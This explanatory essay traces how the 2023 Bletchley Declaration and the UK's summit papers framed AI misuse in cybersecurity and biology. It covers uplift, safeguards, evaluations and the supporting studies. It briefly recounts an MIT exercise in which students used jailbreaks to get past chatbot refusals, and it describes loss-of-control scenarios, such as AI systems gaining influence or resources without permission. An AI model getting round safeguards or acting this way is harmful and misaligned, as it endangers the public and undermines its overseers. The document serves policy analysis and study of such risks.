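# How the 2023 Bletchley Declaration described the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology

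## The Bletchley Declaration and the terms it uses

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement of about 1,300 words on the safety of artificial intelligence. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the two-day AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In the declaration, the governments set out a common view of the possible benefits and harms of the most capable AI models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields where the dangers especially concerned them.

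*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official text published by the UK government, ends with a list of the countries represented. The list includes the EU and countries from five regions: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States in the Americas; Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, the Republic of Korea and Singapore in Asia and the Pacific; Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa. New Zealand joined almost a year later, on 23 October 2024. Its science and technology minister, Judith Collins, called the Declaration "an important international agreement" in a release that Scoop carried as *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*.

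Published counts of the original group differ slightly. The UK's science and technology department counted 28 governments in its written statement of 9 November 2023, published by the UK Parliament as *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration*, a legal commentary by O'Keeffe (2023), counted 27, including the EU. The declaration's list has 29 entries, 28 states and the EU, and a closing note extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations.

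O'Keeffe also described the Declaration as a "non-binding commitment", and its wording supports that description. The governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "resolve". They qualify their proposed actions with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The text contains no penalties and creates no body to check on the signatories.

Later work has nonetheless cited the Declaration as a mandate. At the summit the countries also backed a scientific review of frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew into a series of reports. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), cites the Declaration to explain why it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI. Its paraphrase of the Declaration mentions misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity but omits biotechnology, although the report has a section on biological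 and chemical risks.

### How the text is arranged

The Declaration begins with opportunities for better public services, science, clean energy and progress towards the UN's development goals. It then turns to harms in areas of daily life where AI is already used, such as housing, employment, education and justice, and covers fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content. The fourth paragraph, fewer than 200 words long, deals with frontier AI. The governments distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended problems of control, and say they are especially concerned about such risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", adding disinformation in the same sentence. The next two paragraphs are about cooperation, the second largely about developing countries, and the one after them places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier AI. The first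 part of the agenda that follows is to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them; the second is for each country to develop policies suited to those risks, including tools for safety testing. The governments close by promising to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

The frontier paragraph is therefore a small part of a broad text, and a reader who knows only its phrase about cybersecurity and biotechnology will have a lopsided view of the declaration. But it is also the paragraph closest to the UK's purpose in calling the meeting.

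### The documents around it

The Declaration was one of a series of papers that the UK government issued in under six weeks. The papers differ in authorship and standing, which matters when someone cites one as evidence of what "the summit" thought.

- On 25 September 2023 the government published an introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the scope, five objectives and a glossary. Officials updated it until 31 October.
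- On 25 October came the discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), with two annexes. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote Annex A, on future risks. Annex B concerns safety and security risks from generative AI. Eight outside experts commented on the main paper, which the government presented as a basis for discussion and expressly not as its policy. The date needs a small caution: the press release, the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), puts publication on 26 October, the day of a speech by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. A third annex, of AI scenarios for 2030, dates only from April 2025.
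- On 27 October the government published the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of nine kinds of safety practice for companies to consider. It required none of them. Seven developers released their own safety policies the same day.
- On 1 November the countries agreed the Declaration.
- On 2 November a smaller group, ten countries and the EU together with ten companies, endorsed the statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this group. The Chair's Summary, in which the UK gave its own account of the discussions, has the same date.

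Only the Declaration was agreed to by all 28 countries and the EU. The UK government published the September introduction and the October papers, which define most of the terms.

### Frontier AI

The UK government's *Frontier AI* paper defines frontier AI in its introduction as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that meant mainly large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The paper gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. GO-Science (2023) used the same definition in Annex A.

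Because the definition uses the word "today's", the models that count as frontier change over time. A model at the frontier in 2023 falls behind as better ones appear, but it can still do whatever harm it could do before. The definition covers the models whose abilities people understand least, which suits a meeting about unexpected risks, but it is less helpful for deciding when an older model is safe to ignore.

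The other half of the definition is generality, on which the papers differ slightly. A narrow AI system does one task or a small set of them. The important narrow systems here are biological design tools, which are specialised models that work on biological data, for example to predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. The discussion paper's main survey leaves out powerful narrow systems, though the paper does consider how a general-purpose model might make such tools easier to use. The summit's scope included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, and so does the Declaration. The Declaration therefore covers some of the AI most relevant to biotechnology, which a definition limited to general-purpose models would have excluded.

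### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The UK's introduction gives the example of a "bad actor" who uses new AI capabilities to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and it mentions non-state actors in particular, meaning criminals, terrorists and others who do not act for a government. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a thousand scam emails is misusing it, even if the chatbot works exactly as its makers designed it. If the chatbot recommends a toxic substance as a medicine and the user believes it, someone may be badly hurt, but this is not misuse because nobody intended the harm.

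Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. In its discussion paper, the UK government described two ways this could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions, because the systems are cheap or effective, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Or a system might act to gain influence and reduce human control. The government reported that experts disagreed sharply, especially about the second route, which many thought very unlikely.

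Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A malicious user could cause a loss of control by instructing a system to preserve itself at all costs. The hacking skills that help a criminal would also help a system acquire money or computing power without permission. A test of hacking ability can therefore help assess both risks, even if only one of them prompted the test.

### Dual-use knowledge and uplift

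Most of what worries people about AI in biology and computing is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A researcher who understands how a virus spreads can design a vaccine trial, and a programmer who finds a software flaw can repair it or exploit it. A developer therefore cannot remove everything dangerous from a model without also removing knowledge that makes it useful to a hospital or a security team.

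Uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already have, is a more useful measure of risk than whether the model can produce hazardous information. The AI Safety Institute (2024), the testing body that the UK launched at the summit, measures uplift against existing tools such as internet search. If 30 of 100 novices complete a routine laboratory exercise with web search alone, and 40 of 100 similar novices complete it with web search and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model that recites a textbook perfectly may give no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook just as fast. Uplift can even be negative because, as the institute noted, a model that is often wrong may leave a novice less capable than before.

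The answer also depends on whose uplift one measures. Help that transforms what a beginner can do might save an expert only an afternoon. For an attack that only experts could carry out, the time saved for experts may be the relevant measure.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures that developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for suspicious use. They are sometimes called "guardrails" in the 2023 papers. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the AI Security Institute (the same British institute's name since February 2025), divides safeguards into three groups: those that act on people already using a system, those that keep some people from using it at all, and those meant to keep the first two effective as new attacks appear.

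A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards are meant to block. Unlike ordinary hacking, it does not require breaking into a computer, since the attacker can simply type text into the model's usual input box. In October 2023 the UK government reported that simple jailbreaks were often enough to get past a model's safeguards.

Safeguards also depend on how a developer releases a model. When users reach it through a company's servers, the company can watch for abuse, fix weaknesses and withdraw access. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the company cannot monitor, fix or withdraw copies already downloaded. The discussion paper noted that users could remove such a model's safety features fairly cheaply, and also called open release essential for innovation and wider research, including research on safety. Texts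 from 2023 usually call these models "open source" or "open access".

### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one harmless example, researchers at the AI Safety Institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. This test did not measure uplift, because it had no comparison group of people using a search engine and because answering questions is quite different from doing laboratory work. For that reason, the institute treats question sets as a broad first look and follows them with closer work by specialists, uplift studies on people, and tests of models that act on their own over many steps.

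A safeguard evaluation measures whether safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to write poetry, and testers spend a day trying to extract a poem by rewording the request, disguising it or switching languages. They already know that the underlying model can write poems, so getting one would show only that the safeguard failed. The AI Security Institute recommends that a developer first state what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. The developer should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence of how well they work (preferably with outsiders involved), plan regular retests, and finally judge whether all this is enough.

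"Red teaming", a term common in the summit papers, means examining a system as an adversary would. The tester may be trying to find out what the model can do, how to get round its refusals, or both.

Evaluators can easily confuse the two tests. If a model refuses to answer a set of hazardous questions, a careless evaluator may record a low capability score even though the model could have answered them all correctly. In *Emerging processes*, the UK government therefore suggested giving outside evaluators versions of a model without its safety measures, so that they could see the risk that would remain if users bypassed those measures. This version is the realistic one to test for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the model may be able to remove its safety measures.

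## How misuse became a focus of the summit, March to September 2023

In March 2023, seven months before the summit, the UK government treated misuse as one AI problem among many. On 29 March, ministers presented Parliament with a white paper (a formal statement of intended policy), *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, apply five general principles to AI, with no new law at first. They would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. For instance, a clothes shop's customer-service chatbot would be regulated more lightly than a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis.

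The white paper illustrates the risks with six invented cases: a deepfake pornographic video, an AI assistant that passes on dangerous advice from the internet, a credit-scoring tool that discriminates by race or gender, household devices that record conversations, AI-generated disinformation, and cyber-attacks. In the cyber case, language models help hackers with little skill run phishing campaigns, which trick people into installing malicious software. This is misuse in the sense the summit later adopted. The deepfake and disinformation cases could also involve deliberate harm. The government had therefore noticed misuse by March, but it had not yet made it a separate category or ranked it above unfair lending.

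The white paper also used "security" in a second sense. As part of one of the five principles, it meant mainly that AI systems should withstand attack. Regulators applying the principle were to consider the National Cyber Security Centre's advice on securing machine learning models, which is about protecting models and has little to do with how criminals might use them.

In March, the UK government proposed a central team to watch for risks that no single regulator covered. In a box about the team, it gave two examples of "high impact but low probability" risks: existential risks from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and biosecurity risks from AI. These correspond closely to loss of control and misuse, the two risks the summit later focused on. However, the government proposed only to monitor them, and added that a pro-innovation approach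 meant tolerating some risk. It also thought it too early to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, though it raised the possibility of requiring developers to report models above a certain size.

### From adopting AI to testing it

The Foundation Model Taskforce, which would later test models for biological and cyber risks, began as an industrial project. Ministers announced it in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. It was to invest in infrastructure and public procurement, build "sovereign" British capability and start pilot projects in public services within six months. The April announcement treated safety largely as a condition of adoption, on the reasoning that businesses and the public would use only systems they trusted. It did not mention biological or cyber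 misuse.

The official language changed over the next six weeks. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The three chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce.

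The next day, 21 researchers, some of them employees of the same three companies, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which sorted AI risks much as the summit later did. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics. They proposed testing whether a model had dangerous capabilities and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. They argued that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that its own aims were wrong.

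The paper's list of nine dangerous capabilities starts with cyber-offence, which covers finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, and avoiding detection once inside a network. "Weapons acquisition", a later item, includes helping someone assemble a biological weapon. The list also includes persuasion, deception and political strategy, so the paper covered more than biology and computing.

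Shevlane and colleagues left out harm from models that are bad at important tasks, because tests of accuracy already existed. They also left out "structural" risk, which depends on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because testing a model alone can reveal little about it. These reasons concern what model testing is good for, and do not imply that structural harms are smaller or that governments should discuss them less.

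The paper also exposed a weakness in the white paper's approach. Regulating AI by its use works well when the danger comes from the setting, as when a chatbot gives medical advice. But a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even in a setting that looks harmless. For example, the model behind the clothes shop's chatbot might be able to guide a customer through a serious cyber-attack, even if the shop used it only to answer questions about returns. Someone would have to test the model to find out whether it could.

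Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce and later became one of his two representatives for the summit, made a much stronger claim than anything in the white paper. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported on 5 June that Clifford had said in a television interview that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons or launch large-scale cyber-attacks. The article includes no evidence for this claim. Clifford described these as near-term risks, separate from the longer-term danger of an intelligence greater than our own. He expected that in two years, models would be able to contribute to attacks that killed many people, though not everyone.

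When Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, its topic was "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", rather than misuse specifically. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, he also planned to stress the role of "likeminded allies" in developing an international framework. Eleven days later, the government named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce and made safety research before the summit a key part of its work. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* adds that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes.

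### The American commitments of July

The United States grouped biological and cyber risks together before the UK's summit papers did. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* recounts that on 21 July the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The first was to have people inside and outside the companies test new models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas".

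The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says testers should check whether a system could lower the "barriers to entry" to developing, designing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons. In cybersecurity, they were to check whether it could help someone find and exploit software flaws or carry out an operation, though the document notes that the same abilities might be useful for defence and worth keeping. Testers were also to give significant attention to a model's use of tools and control of physical equipment, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

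The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to new ones more powerful overall than the best models already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies therefore did not promise biological or cyber testing of the models people were using that summer.

*Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, quotes a White House fact sheet that named "biosecurity and cybersecurity" as examples of the most significant sources of AI risk. The Bletchley Declaration used almost the same pair in November. But the White House kept discrimination on the same list as weapons, and other commitments covered privacy and the labelling of AI-generated images and sound. This shows that a government could give biological and cyber misuse special prominence without sending bias to another forum.

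### Early September

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action
- a process for continuing international collaboration
- measures that individual organisations should take to increase safety
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let AI do good around the world

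These objectives do not single out misuse. Without the word "frontier", they would have suited a summit on discrimination equally well. In the surrounding text, the government narrowed the focus to risks that the most powerful systems created or made significantly worse. Its one example was the spread of information "which could undermine biosecurity", and it did not mention cyber-attacks. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, repeated the biosecurity example in its passage on the summit, again without mentioning cyber-attacks there.

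In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained its change of name from "Foundation Model Taskforce". It warned that an AI system that came closer to human ability at writing software could increase cybersecurity threats, and that one that became better at modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. It said the government needed technical tests by a neutral third party to assess such risks, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

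The appointments fitted that purpose. Three of the advisory board's seven initial members came from national security: the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; a deputy national security adviser; and the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two more, Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had co-written the May paper on extreme risks. A third co-author, Divya Siddarth, was joining on secondment to help design social evaluations. These three had argued for testing AI for misuse and misalignment and were now helping the government do it, though the government may well have reached its two categories by other routes too.

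The Frontier AI Taskforce brought in Trail of Bits, a security research firm, to work on cyber risks, and was also in contact with researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. By 30 October it had 11 partner organisations across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, according to the summary of a second progress report by Hogarth (2023), and planned to present its research at the summit. The ministerial statement of 19 September still listed the original aims of strengthening British AI capability and using AI in the public sector among the team's tasks.

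The government had very little test evidence of its own at this stage. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher. His September report described what more capable systems "may" or "could" do. When the summit met, RAND was still comparing language models with ordinary internet search as aids to building biological weapons. The government therefore chose to focus on biology and cybersecurity before it had test results. That does not make the concern unreasonable, since the Taskforce's job was to find out how serious the threat was. Officials made their case from other people's research in the October discussion papers.

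### The introduction of 25 September

The summit's introduction, published on 25 September, finally put misuse first. The UK government said the meeting would focus on two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control. Its examples of misuse were biological and cyber-attacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems, and it warned that lives could be lost. It described loss of control much more vaguely, as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Readers would have had to know the field to picture this danger as easily as misuse.

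Officials revised the web page until 31 October, so this may not be the original wording. The Center for Human-Compatible AI holds a PDF copy of the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* that has the same passage on the two risks. The PDF seems to be an earlier version, because it lacks the web page's later note about extra events held before the summit. The focus was therefore probably not added at the last minute.

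The introduction gives two main reasons for the choice. The first is that a small set of harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, or in a few cases from specialised systems. The second is that progress at the frontier was so fast and unpredictable that an international conversation was urgent. The summit would leave misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to other processes that were already dealing with them. Internationally, these were at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that supports responsible AI) and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. In the UK, the white paper covered them. The UK government said it did not mean to minimise these wider risks and wanted to avoid duplicating existing work. It also wanted a small meeting of around 100 participants.

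The argument from the frontier is good for biological misuse. Whether a model can help a novice carry out difficult laboratory work depends heavily on how capable it is, so the answer is likely to change with new models. The argument is also reasonably good for bias, which people had found in much simpler systems. It is less convincing for misinformation, since a more capable model may also be more persuasive, and Shevlane and colleagues had put persuasion on their list for that reason. For mass automation, it seems to me to point the other way. How many jobs AI can do depends directly on how general and capable the best models are, so automation is at least as much a frontier issue as hacking.

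The argument from existing forums does not explain why the summit took up cyber-attacks but not bias, since the white paper had already put both under domestic consideration. The domestic process was also light. Under the UK government's plan, regulators would apply principles with no statutory force, and people harmed by AI would gain no new rights or routes to redress at that stage.

The UK's division of labour suited rich democracies better than it suited nine of the other countries at Bletchley. These nine, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They therefore had no seat in three of the four international processes named in the introduction. They could still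 take up bias or automation at the United Nations, which the government had mentioned on 4 September.

The government did not keep strictly to the division. Clifford later told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that the summit's agenda had included roundtables on misuse and sessions on how AI might affect society, including bias and discrimination. He also counted electoral interference and misinformation as part of safety. Critics still objected to the summit's narrow scope, both before and after it took place.

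### Why non-state actors

The Guardian reported in September 2023 that the government's concern about misuse had grown partly out of talks with technology executives and partly out of a study in which an AI tool proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. It also reported that officials believed very different governments could agree most easily on misuse by non-state actors, a diplomatic reason that the government's published reasons did not include.

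This press account of private thinking deserves less weight than a published document, but parts of it fit the record well. Sunak had discussed national security risks with three chief executives in May, and the introduction singles out non-state actors without mentioning hostile governments. The molecule study fits less well because it concerned toxic chemicals, while the introduction's examples were biological and digital.

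Agreement mattered more once the guest list grew beyond the "likeminded allies" of June. In August the Labour MP Darren Jones had argued, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), that China ought to attend and that its presence would take military questions off the agenda. He saw little hope of global consensus on those questions anyway, because the UN was deadlocked over autonomous weapons. Governments could agree much more easily about criminals and terrorists, since none of those attending had to defend them.

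CSIS made a similar observation after the summit. Its commentary says the cybersecurity discussion seemed to be limited to non-state actors, whereas China itself was a major concern in the Washington debate. American specialists worried about the theft of AI companies' secrets and about industrial espionage carried out with AI, and there were recent signs that the Chinese government was using generative AI in disinformation aimed at the United States. The hosts had gone to some trouble to invite China and had good reason to avoid an argument between rivals. Frank expected the friendly mood to end soon because countries' interests diverged so sharply on this issue.

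Biological misuse was easier to agree on than hacking. Nearly every country at Bletchley had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, whereas no comparable treaty commits states to stop hacking one another. CSIS reasoned that consensus on biology should be within reach because every country at the summit was a party to the convention, although Israel has never joined it.

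The focus on non-state actors therefore left a larger gap in cybersecurity than in biology. Governments run some of the most capable hacking operations in the world, so a discussion that leaves them out misses a large part of the threat. Other international statements did include them. The UN Secretary-General, for example, warned in a speech of malicious use of AI for "terrorist, criminal or state purposes". The choice of focus also affects what one would test. For small criminal groups, tests would mostly measure how much AI helps a novice, while for state hackers they would measure how much faster the hackers could work and how many more targets they could attack.

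## What the UK's October 2023 papers said about cyber and biological misuse

The UK government published three papers on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. It had few test results of its own, so it relied largely on other people's research. The papers were more cautious than the ministers who presented the work a day later, and they differed from one another on which kind of misuse was most pressing.

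The main discussion paper has no named authors, but it lists eight outside reviewers: Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. According to the acknowledgements, they "only provided comments for consideration", so their names don't imply support for any particular claim. The UK government said that it had concentrated on evidence for risks, and that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated. The paper is therefore an argument for more research and does not try to estimate the overall danger. Officials grouped the risks as societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Under misuse they covered dual-use science, cyber-attacks and disinformation.

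### Biology and chemistry in the discussion paper

In a passage of about 400 words on dual-use science, officials acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk.

They wrote that current models could give scientific knowledge and laboratory instructions tailored to the user, which someone might exploit. Their source was *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. They also cited it for the claim that models had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. They wrote that "studies" had shown that models may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials, but the footnote lists only one, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use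 biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). The students in that study asked about viruses, so it provides no evidence about chemicals.

Officials also made two claims about models connected to other tools. Web search and specialist software could make a model more useful in the laboratory, as a paper on a chemistry assistant called ChemCrow had reported. A model could also direct experiments itself through robots or a "cloud lab", an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely. For this second claim, officials cited *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023).

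Officials also wrote that biological design tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions. Safeguards would be difficult to add because developers often publish such tools openly. AlphaFold 2, one of the section's two examples, is a slightly awkward fit because, as Carter and colleagues pointed out, it predicts the shapes of proteins and does not design them.

Officials expected future models to know more, reason better and make more complex plans. They reported that some people also expected models to produce instructions as images and video. The section's most important qualification is that it was unclear whether frontier models gave people any more capability than existing tools such as web search, because studies had not yet controlled for this. This qualification appears under projected capabilities and not in the list of current abilities, though it applies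 equally to the evidence of 2023.

The UK's October 2023 papers concluded that current AI systems still had a limited effect on biological and chemical security, and were most worrying where supply chains already had weak points. Significant barriers remained for anyone attempting novel laboratory work, although better models and more automation might soon lower some of them.

### What the biology studies had tested

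Six of the section's 16 footnotes cite the NTI report, including those on expert disagreement, future abilities and the remaining barriers. The government cited the report as "forthcoming" on 25 October, so readers could not yet check it. NTI released it in London alongside the summit, according to its *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*.

Carter and colleagues collected expert opinion and ran no experiment. They held structured interviews with more than 30 specialists in AI, biosecurity, bioscience and the governance of new technologies, then discussed their preliminary findings at an online workshop in August 2023. They did not seek a consensus. The experts broadly agreed that AI posed some biological risk but differed on how much, and on which tools were the most dangerous. Several thought a language model could quickly bring a newcomer's understanding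 of a topic up to the level of an undergraduate or even a doctoral student. Some doubted that it would help much more than an ordinary search engine or a video of the work. Academics said their students often studied with chatbots, but the academics themselves found the chatbots imprecise on more advanced questions.

Carter and colleagues concluded that, without safeguards, a malicious beginner could use a model to learn about dangerous pathogens. The beginner would still need money, facilities, materials and "tacit knowledge", the practical skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They thought the language models of the time were unlikely to design toxins or pathogens beyond those in the published literature. Design tools might do so, but using them took expertise, and turning a digital design into a working agent was another major obstacle.

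Soice and colleagues came closer to a test. During a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they divided non-scientist students and instructors into three groups of three or four, excluding anyone with graduate-level scientific training. Each group had an hour and one computer with access to several chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. The groups asked for help in planning and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic, but did no laboratory work. All of them obtained the names of viruses that scientists already regarded as threats, along with information about how laboratories obtain such material. The chatbots gave most of these answers freely. Two groups used well-known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

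Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, but their methods support a much weaker claim. They described the work as a qualitative classroom exercise, without pre-registered experiments, repeated prompts or detailed records, and based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts talk about biological risk. They could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group used search engines alone, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. In one case the chatbots overlooked an important technical obstacle. The researchers judged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

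The exercise is reasonable evidence that the safeguards of mid-2023 were weak. As a measure of uplift it has very little value.

Jonas Sandbrink, an Oxford researcher, also noted that the MIT exercise had no control group looking for the same information on the internet. He made the point in the December 2023 revision of *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, an article the government had cited on biological design tools, and called the risks "still largely speculative" (Sandbrink, 2023). RAND had not yet finished its own comparison.

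Sandbrink also separated two dangers that the discussion paper treats as one. Language models mainly give more people access to existing knowledge. Biological design tools mainly increase the harm that a skilled group could do, perhaps by helping it create something worse than anything in nature. Testing novices would therefore reveal a good deal about the danger from language models but almost nothing about the danger from design tools. Sandbrink distinguished several forms of tacit knowledge as well. A chatbot may never give someone the muscle memory needed to handle a pipette, but it could more plausibly pass on the small unwritten adjustments that an experienced colleague would mention, or combine what specialists in different fields know. The barrier that Carter and colleagues described might therefore weaken for some forms of tacit knowledge but not for others.

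The work on laboratory robots supports a narrower claim than the one in the discussion paper. Elsewhere in the discussion paper, officials said this work helped with chemical synthesis. According to Carter and colleagues, researchers had fully automated some chemistry but only parts of the work with living systems, which was harder. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes withheld their data, code and prompts until later versions of their paper because of safety concerns. That was a sensible precaution, but it made the result harder for others to check.

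### Cyber-attacks in the discussion paper

Officials were more confident about cyber-attacks. They thought frontier AI would probably make existing cyber risks significantly worse, because potentially anyone could use it to write tailored phishing messages or reproduce malicious software. This would let them attack faster and on a larger scale. Officials did not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Defenders were also putting considerable resources into AI, and the example in the footnotes is a $20 million competition launched by the White House and DARPA, the American military research agency.

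The UK government wrote that a model could help people with little skill by suggesting methods of attack, criticising a plan or finding information about a target. Some models had safeguards against this, but users often got round them with jailbreaks. The government said current models gave limited help because their answers often contained invented facts or were unhelpful. It expected them to give more help as they improved.

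AI could save skilled attackers time. Security researchers had shown that it could help create viruses that keep changing to avoid detection, which had previously taken experts a lot of work. Users of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT had helped them rewrite malicious software in other programming languages. Officials cited a 2022 report from the security company Check Point for this, and presented it as the users' claim.

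The evidence was strongest for the use of AI to deceive people. Criminals were already using AI to run scams and steal login details, and available systems could imitate the voice of someone the victim trusted or write persuasive personal messages. Officials considered this a significant risk because most cyber-attackers get into an organisation by deceiving someone who works there, and they cited the government's 2023 survey of security breaches as evidence.

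The papers offered much less support for the statement that AI creates new kinds of attack. Their example was malicious software that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim, taken from a presentation at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. The example shows that people can build AI into malicious software, but it is not evidence about frontier models.

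Officials expected AI to replace some of the human effort in an attack, which would allow more attacks and leave human defenders less time to respond. Future systems might carry out attacks on their own. Officials were particularly concerned about systems that could copy themselves or keep improving their own methods of exploiting software flaws, and some researchers had begun to test for these abilities. They thought AI was also highly likely to help defenders notice unusual activity, scan for weaknesses and deal with insider threats. Defence might still fall behind for a time, because finding and repairing flaws with AI could require much more capable models than existed in 2023. Organisations that built AI into their systems would also give attackers new openings, such as the chance to corrupt a model's training data.

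The section on impact covers energy, transport, health care and finance, all of which attackers were already targeting. The harms it describes include stolen money, disrupted services and the distress of a faked kidnapping. Officials were uncertain about the balance between attack and defence at both the start and the end of the paper.

Much of the evidence on cyber misuse came from companies, press articles and demonstrations, and it is no more rigorous than the evidence on biology. But some of it concerned things criminals were already doing, whereas the biology section contains no case of anyone using AI to make a weapon.

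### Annex A and its scenarios for 2030

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* is marked "Not a statement of government policy" directly below its title. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) prepared it between April and September 2023 from published research and the advice of more than 50 experts. The acknowledgements list many academics, senior figures at Google DeepMind, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials from GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre. Some contributed and others reviewed drafts, but they do not necessarily share the views in the annex. GO-Science warned that many of the experts who expected human-level AI in the near future had a commercial interest in it.

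The annex centres on five scenarios for the future. GO-Science built them by varying what AI can do, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. It gave them no probabilities and stressed that they were not predictions. It left out new government interventions and any largely favourable outcome because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. Since all five scenarios were designed to include problems, their number doesn't indicate how likely those problems are.

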